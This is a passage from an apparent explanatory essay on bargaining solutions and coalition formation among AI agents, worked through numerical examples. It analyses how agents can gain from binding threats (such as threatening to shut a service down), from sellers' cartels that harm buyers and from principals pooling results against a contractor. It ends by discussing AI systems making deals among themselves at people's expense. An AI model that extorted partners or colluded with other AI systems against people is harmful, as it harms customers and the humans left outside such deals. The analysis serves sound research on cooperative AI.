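If agent 1 gets x of the 10 hours, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x). An even split gives 3 × 5 = 15, and 7 hours for agent 1 gives 5 × 3 = 15. The product is largest, at 16, when agent 1 gets 6 hours and agent 2 gets 4. Each agent then has 4 hours more than it would have without a deal.

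When two agents can divide a fixed total s one for one, the rule gives agent 1 half of s + d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the agents' disagreement payoffs. An agent therefore gains half an hour for every hour it adds to its own disagreement payoff or takes off the other agent's.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The most disputed of Nash's conditions is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains that Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised Nash's solution for lacking monotonicity. Under this condition, agent 2 should not end up worse off if new options leave agent 1's best possible payoff unchanged and let agent 2 get at least as much as before at every possible payoff for agent 1.

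An agent can lose under Nash's solution when the available options improve. Suppose that two agents get 0 without a deal and can choose among the payoffs (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or randomise among them. Nash's solution gives each agent 75. Now a new plan becomes available that gives 100 to agent 1 and 70 to agent 2. The product of the gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's solution switches to the new plan, and agent 2 gets 5 less than before.

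The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution first finds the most each agent could gain if the other got only its disagreement payoff. It then gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains, using the largest fraction possible. In the example, both maximum gains are 100. Each agent gets 75 before the new plan becomes available and about 76.9 afterwards, when they randomise between the new plan and (0, 100).

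In the original division of 10 hours, the two solutions agree. Each agent could gain at most 8 hours, so giving both the same fraction of their maximum gain means 4 extra hours each. Now suppose that agent 2's task takes only 4 hours and it has no use for more. Nash's solution is still 6 and 4, because the agents have lost only outcomes they would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes, because agent 1 could still gain 8 hours but agent 2 could gain only 4. Each gets two thirds of its maximum gain, which leaves agent 1 with 7.33 hours and agent 2 with 2.67.

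Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but not monotonicity, and the reverse is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Independence is practical for software agents because they don't need to agree on a full list of options they will never use, and neither can improve its share by adding such options. The objection is that unused options can matter in bargaining. An agent that gives up a very favourable outcome could reasonably ask for something in return, but under Nash's solution it gets no compensation for this.

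### Two vendors and a side payment

If the agents can pay each other, much of this dispute disappears. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The last two columns of the table split each pair of payoffs into two parts, used below.

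| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Payoffs | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airport, airport** | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| **Airport, beach** | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| **Beach, airport** | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| **Beach, beach** | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they earn 300 and 100. Their joint total is highest, at 680, when vendor 1 is at the beach and vendor 2 is at the airport. Vendor 2 would then earn only 80, so it would refuse unless it got something in return.

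If contracts bind but the vendors cannot pay each other, they can still take turns at the beach. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each vendor the beach half the time, for averages of 420 for vendor 1 and 140 for vendor 2. The egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, gives vendor 1 the beach one day in three, for averages of 360 and 160.

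When side payments are possible, all three rules split the gain from agreement equally. The vendors can earn 680 together, which is 280 more than without an agreement, so each gains 140. Vendor 1 takes the beach, earns 600 and pays 160 to vendor 2, which leaves vendor 1 with 440 and vendor 2 with 240.

Kalai and Kalai reach the same division without first working out what the vendors would do if the talks failed. They split every pair of payoffs into a cooperative part, which is the average of the two payoffs, and a competitive part, which is half the difference between them. The vendors always get the same amount in the cooperative part, so both want the largest one, 340. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, in which one vendor's gain is the other's loss. Vendor 1 can guarantee itself 100 in this game by choosing the beach, and vendor 2 can limit vendor 1 to 100 by choosing the beach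 too. Adding the two parts gives 340 + 100 = 440 for vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for vendor 2. Kalai and Kalai call this division the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution that meets five conditions. Four are fairly mild. For example, the shares must add up to the highest joint total, and adding a constant to an agent's payoffs must raise its share by that constant. The fifth requires that an additional strategy never reduce an agent's share. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by arguing that an arbitrator should reward agents for offering more options, or at least not punish them, but the condition also rewards agents for being able to do harm.

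### When threats bind as firmly as promises

Neither vendor had to threaten anything, since both would have chosen the beach anyway. In the 1953 paper, Nash extended his theory to situations in which threats matter. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes the version with side payments. Each agent first declares a threat, the strategy it will use if the talks break down, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The agents then coordinate to earn the highest joint total, s, and share the gain equally.

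If the threats would give the agents π₁ and π₂, agent 1 ends up with ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂) and agent 2 with ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). Each agent therefore chooses its threat to make the difference between the two payoffs as favourable to itself as possible, and will accept a threat that lowers its own payoff if it lowers the other agent's more. The resulting division is called the coco value.

A game that Kohlberg and Neyman analyse shows how much threats can change the division. In an AI version, agent 1 runs a service that agent 2 uses. Agent 1 can keep it running or shut it down, and agent 2 can pay a low fee or a high one.

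| | Agent 2 pays the low fee | Agent 2 pays the high fee |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps the service running** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent 1 shuts it down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without an agreement, agent 1 keeps the service running, agent 2 pays the low fee, and they get 1 and 5. This outcome is efficient, so an agreement cannot increase the total of 6. But if agent 1 can bind itself to shut the service down unless they reach a deal, both agents have a disagreement payoff of 0, and they split the 6 equally. The threat raises agent 1's payoff from 1 to 3, even though agent 1 never carries it out.

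An agent gains less from a threat that would hurt it more to carry out. If agent 1 would lose a payoff of 1 by shutting down while agent 2 paid the low fee, agent 1 would get 2.5 and agent 2 would get 3.5. The coalition values v(S) from the previous sections do not reflect this loss. Agent 1's value is 1, which it can guarantee by keeping the service running. Agent 2's value is 0, which assumes that agent 1 shuts the service down, but agent 1 cannot both keep it running and shut it down. The Shapley value based on these numbers is 3.5 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2, whether or not agent 1 would lose anything by shutting down.

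An agent receives more if it can make a more damaging threat. If a shutdown would also destroy 10 units of agent 2's other assets, with no further loss to agent 1, the coco value would give payoffs of 8 to agent 1 and −2 to agent 2. Each additional unit of harm that agent 1 could do raises its payoff by half a unit. An agent that expects its partners to divide gains by the coco value therefore has a reason to acquire ways of hurting them.

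This depends on agent 1 being able to commit to its threat. Once the talks have failed, shutting down gives it 0 and carrying on gives it 1, so an unenforced threat would not be credible. In a passage that Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call threats variable if each side can choose a retaliatory strategy and commit to using it, and fixed if the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement.

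Threats are variable only if an agent can bind itself without the other's consent. Enforceable contracts alone do not allow this, because both agents must agree to a contract, and agent 2 would never sign one that obliges agent 1 to shut off its service. If a court upholds agreements but not extortion, Nash's fixed disagreement point is the better model. A device that lets an agent irrevocably fix its own future behaviour supports threats as well as promises. The kind of enforcement therefore affects how AI agents will divide their gains, as well as whether they can cooperate.

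### Threats among several agents

Harsanyi extended Nash's model to larger groups in 1963, and Kohlberg and Neyman give a simple formula for the result. For every coalition S, they imagine a contest in which S and everyone else each act as one player, and each side tries to maximize its total payoff minus the other's. δ(S) is the largest difference that S can guarantee. For the grand coalition, which contains every agent, δ is the highest joint total. To find an agent's value, they average δ(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain the agent, then average the results over all sizes.

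In the previous section's example, A and B together earn 80, A and C earn 60, B and C earn 40, and all three earn 100. Each agent earns nothing alone. If A faces B and C, it earns 0 and they earn 40, so δ(A) is 0 − 40 = −40.

| | Average for one-agent coalitions | Average for two-agent coalitions | Grand coalition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −40 | 70 | 100 | **43.3** |
| **B** | −60 | 60 | 100 | **33.3** |
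| **C** | −80 | 50 | 100 | **23.3** |

These are the same Shapley values as in the previous section, which used a different calculation. The two methods agree here because no coalition can affect what those outside it earn.

Now suppose that C becomes able to inflict a loss of 30 on either of the others without losing anything itself. Every coalition that includes C can then get 30 further ahead of its opponents, except the grand coalition, which has no opponents. C's value rises to 43.3, while A's falls to 33.3 and B's to 23.3. C has gone from the weakest position to the strongest without contributing more to the project. C's gain is two thirds of the loss it can inflict, compared with half in a two-agent game, and the fraction gets closer to one as the group grows.

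Kohlberg and Neyman prove that theirs is the only solution that meets five axioms. Four are versions of the axioms for the Shapley value. Under the new one, balanced threats, every agent's value is zero if no coalition can guarantee itself a lead and the highest joint total is zero. The solution also never gives an agent less than that agent could guarantee on its own. Kohlberg and Neyman use it to estimate the value of an official's power to grant building permits. As this use suggests, the solution measures what an agent's position is worth, including any opportunity to extract payments. It doesn't show that the division is deserved.

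### One solution behind several

Harsanyi's 1963 theory contains the Nash, Shapley and coco solutions. The coco and Shapley values both assume that payoffs are transferable. To do without that assumption, we can take any efficient outcome and find the rate at which a small change there would trade one agent's payoff for the other's. We use this rate as the exchange rate of an imaginary currency, convert all payoffs into that currency, calculate the coco value, and convert back. If the result is the outcome we started from, neither agent owes the other a payment, so the outcome is a solution even though the currency does not exist.

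Suppose two agents can divide 12 hours of computing time and get nothing without a deal. Agent 1's payoff equals its hours, but agent 2's is the square root of its hours, because each extra hour is worth less to it. If agent 1 gets 8 hours and agent 2 gets 4, their payoffs are 8 and 2. Moving one hour from agent 1 to agent 2 would lower agent 1's payoff by 1 and raise agent 2's by about 0.25, so one unit of agent 2's payoff trades for about 4 units of agent 1's. At that rate, agent 2's payoff of 2 is worth 8 units of agent 1's, so the two agents gain equally from the deal. This split is also the Nash bargaining solution, because it maximises the product of the two payoffs.

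The same procedure gives the coco value if the agents can pay each other, and the Shapley value if they can pay each other and outsiders cannot affect what a coalition earns. The exchange rates also indicate how much weight each agent's payoff would need in a single shared goal.

*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) links two of these solutions more directly. It splits bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts, much as Kalai and Kalai split games, and turns the split into an axiom. Among the solutions that do not depend on the units of payoff, only Nash's satisfies this axiom.

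These links give some reason to think that theorists have found a natural answer rather than several arbitrary ones. They also make the problem with threats hard to avoid. In games where agents can choose their threats, Harsanyi's general solution rewards agents for being able to harm others.

### Can a solution reward threats less?

One response is to accept that agents can gain by making threats. If agents can commit themselves, disliking the outcome is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. Agents that care about one another already have lower payoffs from causing harm, and laws and customs against extortion can be seen as agreements already in force. But a developer who chooses how an AI agent will bargain does more than predict, because the choice affects what other agents will find worth building.

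Any solution that ignores threats but keeps Kalai and Kalai's other four conditions must sometimes leave an agent worse off for having an extra option. The game of chicken shows how this can happen. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver's car visibly cannot turn, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once the car can turn, the opponent can ask that driver to swerve some of the time.

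The simplest threat-resistant approach starts from an equilibrium of the game without an agreement and divides any gain equally. Neither agent's fallback is then an action it would take only to pressure the other. The service provider and its customer would stay at 1 and 5, and the vendors would still get 440 and 240. But many games have several equilibria, and each agent will favour a different one. A tiny change in one payoff can also suddenly switch the equilibrium and greatly change the division.

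The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, avoids these jumps. It averages two imaginary cases, with a different agent moving first in each. The first mover knows that the other will do what is best for itself, and can pay it just enough to make up for acting differently. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first mover the payoff it could already get, and keeps the rest.

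If the service provider moves first, it keeps the service running, because shutting down would leave nothing to extract. Its customer could get 5 by paying the low fee, which leaves 1 of the total of 6 for the provider. If the customer moves first, it pays the low fee and keeps 5. The provider gets 1 in both cases, so being able to shut down gains it nothing, even if the customer would lose 10 or 1,000 from a shutdown.

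The ROSE value is less vulnerable to threats than the coco value, but it still rewards some. Suppose the provider can also set up the service to stop only if the customer pays the low fee. If the provider moves first with this option, the customer does best by paying the high fee and getting 4, so the provider can extract 2. Averaged over the two possible orders of moving, the provider now gets 1.5 and the customer 4.5. Making the stoppage more harmful would not raise the provider's share further, because that share depends on how much the provider can extract, not on how much damage it could do.

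It is also hard to say whether refusing to help is a threat, since businesses ordinarily refuse to serve customers who don't pay enough. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one agent can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. Under the coco value, the recipient pays 2, so each gains 1. Under the ROSE value, the helper only recovers its cost and the recipient keeps the entire gain of 2. One objection to the ROSE value is that, by the same reasoning, a baker would receive next to nothing for bread already in the oven. The baker could take binding orders before baking, but would then only cover the cost of the ingredients.

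This result changes if the agents can name a price and refuse to trade at any other. Whichever agent moves first can then take the whole gain, and on average they split it equally. So the ROSE value gives sellers a reasonable share only if they can turn down low offers in the modeled game. The same kind of move lets the service provider make its conditional threat.

The vendor example raises a further doubt about the ROSE value. If vendor 1 moves first, it takes the beach and pays vendor 2 only 20 to go to the airport, leaving them with 580 and 100. If vendor 2 moves first, it can secure 140, and vendor 1 gets 540. The ROSE value is the average, 560 and 120, so vendor 1 receives 260 of the 280 that the agreement adds. Neither vendor makes a threat here, so the ROSE value does more than remove the reward for threats. Someone who objects to the coco value only because of extortion has no obvious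 reason to accept this division.

Without side payments, there can be several ROSE solutions, and the agents have to bargain over which to use. They could bargain in further rounds, each guaranteeing both agents at least what the previous round secured, so that less and less remains in dispute. This seems plausible if each round's result is binding, but nobody has proved that it works in general, and a stubborn agent could still hold out for whatever remains. The ROSE value also has weaker theoretical support than the coco value. A short proof from simple axioms singles it out only when one of the two agents can do nothing except pay.

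Curello and Jindani (2025), in *A monotone solution to the problem of bargaining with transfers*, propose a solution that does not use a disagreement point. In their example, one housemate values room A at 6 and room B at 2, and the other values them at 4 and 2. Giving room A to the first housemate is efficient, with a total value of 8. An agent's claim is its payoff from its favourite option, which is 6 for the first housemate and 4 for the second. If the first received its full claim, the second would get the remaining 2, and if the second received its full claim, the first would get 4. The solution averages these cases and gives the housemates 5 and 3, so the first takes room A and pays the second 1.

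Curello and Jindani show that six axioms lead to this solution, which for larger groups is the Shapley value of the coalitions' claims. Their distinctive axiom is that raising an agent's payoff in one of the options, even at the others' expense, must not make that agent worse off. Since failure to agree does not enter the calculation, an agent cannot gain by making failure worse. But it can gain from an extreme option that would never be chosen. If the housemates added an arrangement worth 7 to the second and −10 to the first, the division would shift to 3.5 and 4.5. The solution also assumes that smaller groups can achieve nothing on their own, which fails if, for example, a housemate offered 3 could get 4 by renting elsewhere and would therefore turn the offer down.

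### Agents with different solutions

Rational choice theory doesn't determine which of these solutions two AI agents should use. Kalai and Kalai note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have large sets of equilibria, and they propose the coco value as a natural choice. It is practical for software because two agents that know the payoffs can calculate it quickly and get the same answer. But it requires side payments and agents that care only about their average payoff. Kalai and Kalai's extension to private information also requires that the agents can check the relevant facts afterwards.

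Nash assumed that both agents have equal bargaining skill, which is reasonable for two copies of one model but not for a frontier model negotiating with a much weaker one. Copies would probably also agree on which bargaining solution is right, though agents from different developers may not.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that developers who train agents separately, before the agents meet, may give them incompatible norms for dividing gains. It describes such norms as welfare functions, which rank outcomes by combining the agents' payoffs. Conflicts between norms become an obstacle in asymmetric situations, where different reasonable norms favour different agents. They do not arise when the agents' interests coincide, or in simple social dilemmas where mutual cooperation is the obvious goal.

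The agents with 10 hours to share are in this position if agent 2 can use only 4 hours. Suppose agent 1's developer chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and agent 2's developer chose Nash's. Agent 1 then demands 7.33 hours and agent 2 demands 4, a total of 11.33. If neither gives way, agent 1 gets 2 hours and agent 2 gets none, although either solution would have given both agents far more. If the developers' choices were swapped, the agents would demand only 6 and 2.67 hours and could agree at once.

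*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* proposes norm-adaptive policies, which let an agent follow different norms depending on the circumstances. An agent that simply adopts its partner's norm avoids deadlock but gives every partner a reason to claim to hold whichever norm benefits it most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* addresses this problem by allowing an agent to accept less than it considers fair, provided that the other agent also gets less than the first agent considers fair for it. The other agent then gains nothing by insisting on a self-serving standard of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this in a model where each agent has a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes that do not count as exploiting it.

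In the dispute over computing time, each agent could receive what the other's norm allows it. Agent 1 would get 6 hours and agent 2 would get 2.67, both much more than without a deal, but 1.33 hours would go to waste. Agent 1 would also have got 6 hours by accepting Nash's solution, so it gains nothing from its more demanding norm. If agent 2 allows it slightly less than 6 hours, agent 1 does worse than if it had accepted Nash's solution.

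The same principle works when one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose an agent demands 60 of 100 from a partner that considers 50 fair. The partner can accept with a probability just under five sixths, so that the demanding agent gets slightly less than 50 on average. The partner still averages about 33, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused. The partner must be able to commit to refusing some offers that it would be better off accepting.

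Such rules limit the damage from incompatible norms, but they waste part of the gain. Developers could avoid the waste by agreeing on one solution before their agents meet. This should be easiest before they know which disputes will arise, because a developer who knows that its agent will be agent 1 has a reason to insist on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

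## Agreements that affect agents outside the coalition

The coalition values v(S) in the earlier sections work only when outsiders cannot affect what a coalition earns. Agents that sell to the same customers or share a resource affect one another's earnings, and economists call these effects externalities. Externalities make v(S) ambiguous and can keep agents from cooperating fully even when every agreement binds. With externalities, an agreement can also be efficient for the agents who sign it and still harm everyone else.

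### Three sellers in one market

Suppose three AI agents, X, Y and Z, sell the same digital product for different companies. Each chooses how many units to sell, and the market price is 12 minus the total number sold. Extra units cost nothing to produce, so an agent's payoff is the number of units it sells multiplied by the price.

If the other agents sell Q units in total, an agent that sells q units earns q(12 − Q − q), which is highest when q = (12 − Q)/2. When m independent sellers all follow this rule, each sells 12/(m + 1) units and earns 144/(m + 1)². Agents with a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit act as one seller. In the table, they are assumed to share this profit equally.

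| | Units sold | Price | X earns | Y earns | Z earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three together** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **X alone, Y and Z together** | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| **All separate** | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

No single number can serve as v(X), because X alone earns 16 if Y and Z work together and 9 if they do not. X benefits from their pact because Y and Z cut their joint sales from 6 units to 4 to raise the price, and X responds by selling 4 units instead of 3. Y and Z lose money by cooperating, earning 16 between them instead of 18.

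### The cautious value

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conversion still gives each coalition a single number, the most it can guarantee itself, which theorists call its alpha value. X's alpha value is 0 because Y and Z could sell 12 units in total and drive the price to zero. Each pair also has an alpha value of 0, because the third agent could drive the price to zero by itself. All three agents together can earn 36. The core based on these values therefore contains every division of the 36 that gives nobody a negative payoff, including the one that gives X everything.

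Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, call such behaviour by outsiders "bloodthirsty". Y and Z would have to give up all their own profit to hold X's profit to zero, whereas defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits the defector. If every agent does what is best for itself after the talks fail, an agent that walks out earns at least 9, so it would refuse any smaller offer. The cautious value would be more realistic if agents could commit in advance to flooding the market, like the bargainers who commit to threats in the previous section.

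A theorist could instead assume that the agents left behind always split up, or that they always stay together. If they split up, a lone agent can count on 9 and a pair on 16, so the core contains the equal division of 12 each. If they stay together, each agent can get 16 by leaving. Keeping all three would then take 48, but they have only 36 to divide, so the core is empty. Economists have made both assumptions in studies of international pollution agreements, and Ray and Vohra point out that the results depend on which one they choose.

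### The partition function

A partition function gives a coalition a separate value for each way the outsiders might group themselves. Theorists write it v(S, π), where S is the coalition and π lists all the groups. X alone has a value of 16 if Y and Z form a group, and 9 if they stay separate. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the idea in 1963.

The values in a partition function usually come from an underlying game like the one above. Members of a coalition can make binding agreements with each other but not with outsiders, so the coalitions play non-cooperatively, each choosing its best joint action given what the other coalitions do.

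The extra detail makes large groups even harder to analyse. A game with three agents requires 10 values instead of 7, and one with ten agents requires 562,595 instead of 1,023. A partition function also doesn't determine which groups will form, so X still has to work out what Y and Z will do next before it leaves a coalition.

### Whether an agent should leave the cartel

Suppose X, Y and Z are discussing a binding agreement to act as one seller and earn 12 each. X could refuse to sign, hoping that Y and Z will sign without it, which would give X 16. But Y and Z would then earn only 8 each, and either could get 9 by leaving too. All three would end up with 9 each, so X does better by signing.

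If the three agents had only promised to sell 2 units each, X could break its promise and sell 4 while the others still sold 2. X would then earn 16 and the others 8 each. A binding contract prevents this, but it cannot stop an agent from refusing to sign. An agent that refuses to sign has to expect the others to respond, whereas one that breaks a promise can take their current sales as given.

Ray and Vohra build a general theory on this reasoning. All the agents begin in one coalition. Any group can leave to form its own coalition, but it can never return or join with agents from another. The agents in each coalition can bind themselves to a joint plan, which must be their best response to the other coalitions' plans.

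The theory works backwards from the case in which every agent is alone. This grouping is stable because nobody can split any further. A larger grouping is stable if no group can gain by leaving and setting off a series of splits that ends in another stable grouping. If several groups would have to leave, each must have a reason to leave. Ray and Vohra call the agreements that pass this test equilibrium binding agreements. Since negotiations begin with everyone together, Ray and Vohra predict that the agents will stop at the first stable grouping, the one with the least splitting.

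In the three-seller market, a pact between two sellers is unstable, so an agent that leaves the cartel can expect only 9. The theory therefore predicts a full cartel. Its members can divide the 36 in any way that gives each at least 9, a much narrower range than the alpha values allow.

### When agents leave gains unclaimed

With five sellers in the same market, the full cartel fails. It would earn 36, or 7.2 per agent. If one agent leaves, the other four can compete against it as a single seller, but they would earn only 4 each. They do better if they split into two pairs, which earn 4.5 per member. The market then has three independent sellers earning 9 each, so the agent that left gets 9, more than its 7.2 share in the cartel.

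The pairs are stable. If one member left its partner, it would earn 5.76 at first. But the members of the other pair would then earn only 2.88 each, so they would split up too, and all five agents would end up with 4 each. An agent that leaves the full cartel can therefore count on 9. Every agent has this option, so keeping all five in the cartel would take 45, but the cartel earns only 36. The theory predicts two pairs and a lone seller, who earn 27 in total.

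Ray and Vohra find that the full cartel is stable with two, three, four or nine sellers, but not with five, six, seven or eight, and they leave open whether the pattern continues. Stability depends on what the remaining agents would do after one leaves. The first agent to leave can profit from their cooperation if they have a stable arrangement to fall back on, but leaving is not worthwhile if they would break up.

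Full cooperation can fail with only three agents. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give an example in which agents contribute to something they can all use. In an AI version, three shopping agents maintain a shared list of fraudulent websites. If all three contribute, each gets 12. If one refuses and the other two continue, the free rider gets 16 and the others get 7 each. If all three act separately, each gets 6.

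These payoffs are similar to the cartel's, but the two remaining agents now prefer to stay together, because each gets 7 that way and 6 if they split. The agent that refuses can therefore count on getting 16. The other two still pay for the list, and the total payoff is 30 instead of 36.

In a model with more agents, whether everyone cooperates depends on how many there are. If s agents pay for the shared good, each of them gets 1 + s/4 and each free rider gets 1 + s/2. If three agents all pay, each gets 1.75, but one that leaves the other two to pay gets 2. If four agents all pay, each gets 2. If one left, one of the remaining three would leave too, as in the three-agent case, and the first to leave would still get only 2, so it has no reason to go. If five agents all pay, each gets 2.25, but one that leaves the stable group of four gets 3. Ray and Vohra prove that everyone cooperates in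 this model only when the number of agents is a power of two. With seven agents, for example, four pay and three ride free.

In these examples, the agents know everything about one another and can write any contract at no cost. Ray and Vohra also prove that, for any group of three or more agents with at least three strategies each, there are games in which every equilibrium binding agreement is inefficient, and that this remains true when the payoffs change slightly. With two agents, the theory predicts an efficient outcome under mild conditions, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with its only partner leaves no coalition to exploit.

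### Contracts that expire or can be reopened

The theory's main weakness is that agents can split up but never come back together. In the fraud-list example, the two paying agents might dissolve their pact to draw the free rider into a new agreement. The 2013 survey by Ray and Vohra examines what happens when agents can come back together.

Suppose each contract lasts one period and agents value a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. An agent that leaves gets 16. The other two then dissolve their pact, all three get 6 for one period, and they sign a new three-way contract. Over the first two periods, leaving is worth 16 + 6δ and staying is worth 12 + 12δ, so agents stay if δ is above two thirds.

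AI agents that can draft a new contract within seconds would have a δ close to 1, so they should be able to cooperate here. But speed would not help if a free rider got 19 instead of 16, because leaving would be worth 19 + 6δ, which is more than 12 + 12δ however patient the agents are. They would cycle forever between full cooperation, free riding and no cooperation, with an average payoff of about 9.67 each instead of 12.

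Contracts that last until all their signatories agree to end them can solve the fraud-list problem. The two paying agents dissolve their pact, all three sign a lasting contract, and nobody can then leave without the others' consent. Renegotiation of this kind eventually produces an efficient outcome when coalitions do not affect outsiders, as an earlier section explained, but it may not when there are externalities.

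Suppose that X and Y are bound to a partnership that pays them 5 each, while Z gets nothing. If they ended it, all three would get 6 each. But Y and Z would then form a partnership worth 10 to each of them, and X would get nothing. X therefore refuses to release Y, even though all three would be better off at first. Y and Z could persuade X to release Y by paying X enough to cover its loss, or by making a binding promise not to work together.

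Payments of this kind can also create new problems. Suppose that three agents get 6 each when they work separately, but if any two form a partnership, those two get 5 each and the third gets nothing. A partnership leaves all three worse off, but Ray and Vohra describe a result by Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel in which two agents form one anyway so that the outsider will pay them to dissolve it. After the outsider pays, the agents can form another partnership and demand payment again.

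The problem arises because two agents can hurt the third without its consent. Gomes and Jehiel show that payments do lead to an efficient outcome if there is an efficient arrangement that no group can leave in a way that makes a non-participant worse off. Enforcement alone therefore doesn't guarantee efficiency, which also depends on which moves require the consent of the agents they would harm.

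### What a cartel costs its customers

So far, "efficient" has meant efficient for the sellers. To include the buyers, we can measure their gain as what the product is worth to them minus what they pay for it. In the three-seller market, this gain is half the square of the number of units sold.

| | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All sellers separate** | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
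| **Two together, one alone** | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| **All three together** | 36 | 18 | 54 |

The full cartel earns the sellers 9 more than competition does, but it costs the buyers 22.5. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn of this danger when they note that cooperation between pricing algorithms may be collusion against customers. Buyers can also benefit when sellers fail to cooperate fully. When five sellers split into two pairs and a lone seller, they earn 9 less than in a full cartel, and their customers gain 22.5.

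In principle, the buyers could make a deal with the cartel. If the sellers supplied 12 units at a price of zero, the total gain would be 72. The buyers could pay a fixed fee of 45 for this, which would leave the sellers with 45 instead of 36 and the buyers with 27 instead of 18. But with thousands of buyers, each would prefer the others to pay, which is the free-rider problem again. Buyers are usually too numerous to negotiate with one another as sellers can.

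Agreements can help outsiders as well as hurt them. A rival that stays out of a two-seller pact earns 16 instead of 9, and free riders on the fraud list benefit from a service they do not pay for, but the partnership between Y and Z reduces X's payoff from 6 to 0. Whether easier enforcement is good or bad for third parties therefore depends on what the agreements are about.

### Employers that pool their information

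A coalition can also gain at the expense of someone who works for it. In contract theory, a principal pays a contractor (usually called the agent) for work but sees only the results, not the effort. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) analyses several principals who each give the same contractor a separate task. The principals share the results with one another and offer a joint contract that maximises their total gain.

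In one of their examples, a task succeeds with probability 1/2 if the contractor makes an effort and 1/3 if it does not. Effort costs the contractor 1/18, and success is worth 1 to the principal. A single principal must pay the contractor 1/3 upon success to make the effort worthwhile. On average, the principal then gains 1/3, and the contractor gains 1/9 after the cost of its effort.

Two principals acting separately would gain 2/3 in total, and the contractor would gain 2/9. If they cooperate, they can pay the contractor 4/5 when both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. Making an effort on both tasks is still at least as good for the contractor as any alternative. The principals' total gain rises to 4/5, and the contractor's falls to 4/45. The contractor does the same work and the total surplus is still 8/9, so the principals' extra gain comes entirely from the contractor.

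Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, for every task that fits the model, identical principals can capture as close to the entire surplus as they like if there are enough of them. A single good result may be luck, but a large number of results shows fairly accurately what the contractor did. The principals can therefore get the work they want while paying the contractor little more than its costs. Even two principals can sometimes gain a great deal. In the most extreme cases, cooperation multiplies their total gain by almost the number of actions the contractor can choose from for each task.

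The form of the contract can protect the contractor. If the contractor receives a fixed share of the value it produces, the principals gain nothing by cooperating. They gain little if the contract puts a small fixed limit on how much each principal's payment can vary with the other principals' results. A percentage limit is much less effective and can leave the principals with almost all of the gain from cooperating.

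The theorem assumes that the principals have already formed a coalition, that the results of different tasks are independent, and that the contractor has no rivals and cannot bargain over the terms. When the tasks differ, finding the best joint contract can be computationally intractable for large numbers of principals. The model is not specific to AI, but AI agents that hire the same person or the same AI service could easily pool their results. The principals would then benefit from an agreement among themselves even if the contractor willingly signed the resulting contract.

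### Deals among AI agents at people's expense

Some people who write about AI safety expect AI systems to reach agreements with one another more easily than people can, and fear that these agreements will leave people out. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for making existing institutions such as law more likely to survive into an age of powerful AI. Critics reply that AI systems that can settle their disputes directly will not need human laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they will have less reason to preserve those laws.

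European colonialism is one analogy. The European powers often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa among themselves. An African state would have been badly mistaken to expect protection from the laws the Europeans used with each other. Similarly, AI systems built by rival companies might compete fiercely and still make deals at the expense of people.

Sceptics doubt that AI systems will find it so easy to cooperate. A program that can copy itself to other computers may be hard to punish, so it can break a deal more easily. AI systems may also have more varied goals than people do, which would give them less common ground and make it harder for them to predict one another. Greater intelligence should help them cheat as well as cooperate, although it should also help them detect cheating. Another reply is that AI systems good at finding mutually beneficial deals could also make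 such deals with people.

The colonial analogy shows that rivals can cooperate against a third party, but it is little evidence of how likely AI systems are to do so. The theory of binding agreements partly supports the sceptics, because even perfect enforcement does not ensure that all the agents will form one coalition. But a smaller coalition can still do serious harm, as Y and Z do when they leave X with nothing. Many AI agents will also act for human owners, who may profit from a deal that harms other people.

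Whether AI agents would include people in their agreements depends partly on what people could contribute or withhold. If the agents need electricity, property or legal permission that people control, a coalition that leaves those people out is worth less to its members. People who control nothing the agents need would have to rely on the agents' goals, or on outside limits on which agreements the agents can enforce.

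## Commitment through code that other agents can read

The previous sections mostly assumed that agreements bind. The agents' own code is one way they could be made to bind. A person cannot show a partner exactly how they will decide, but a program's owner can publish its code, and a partner that has read the code can make its own action depend on it.

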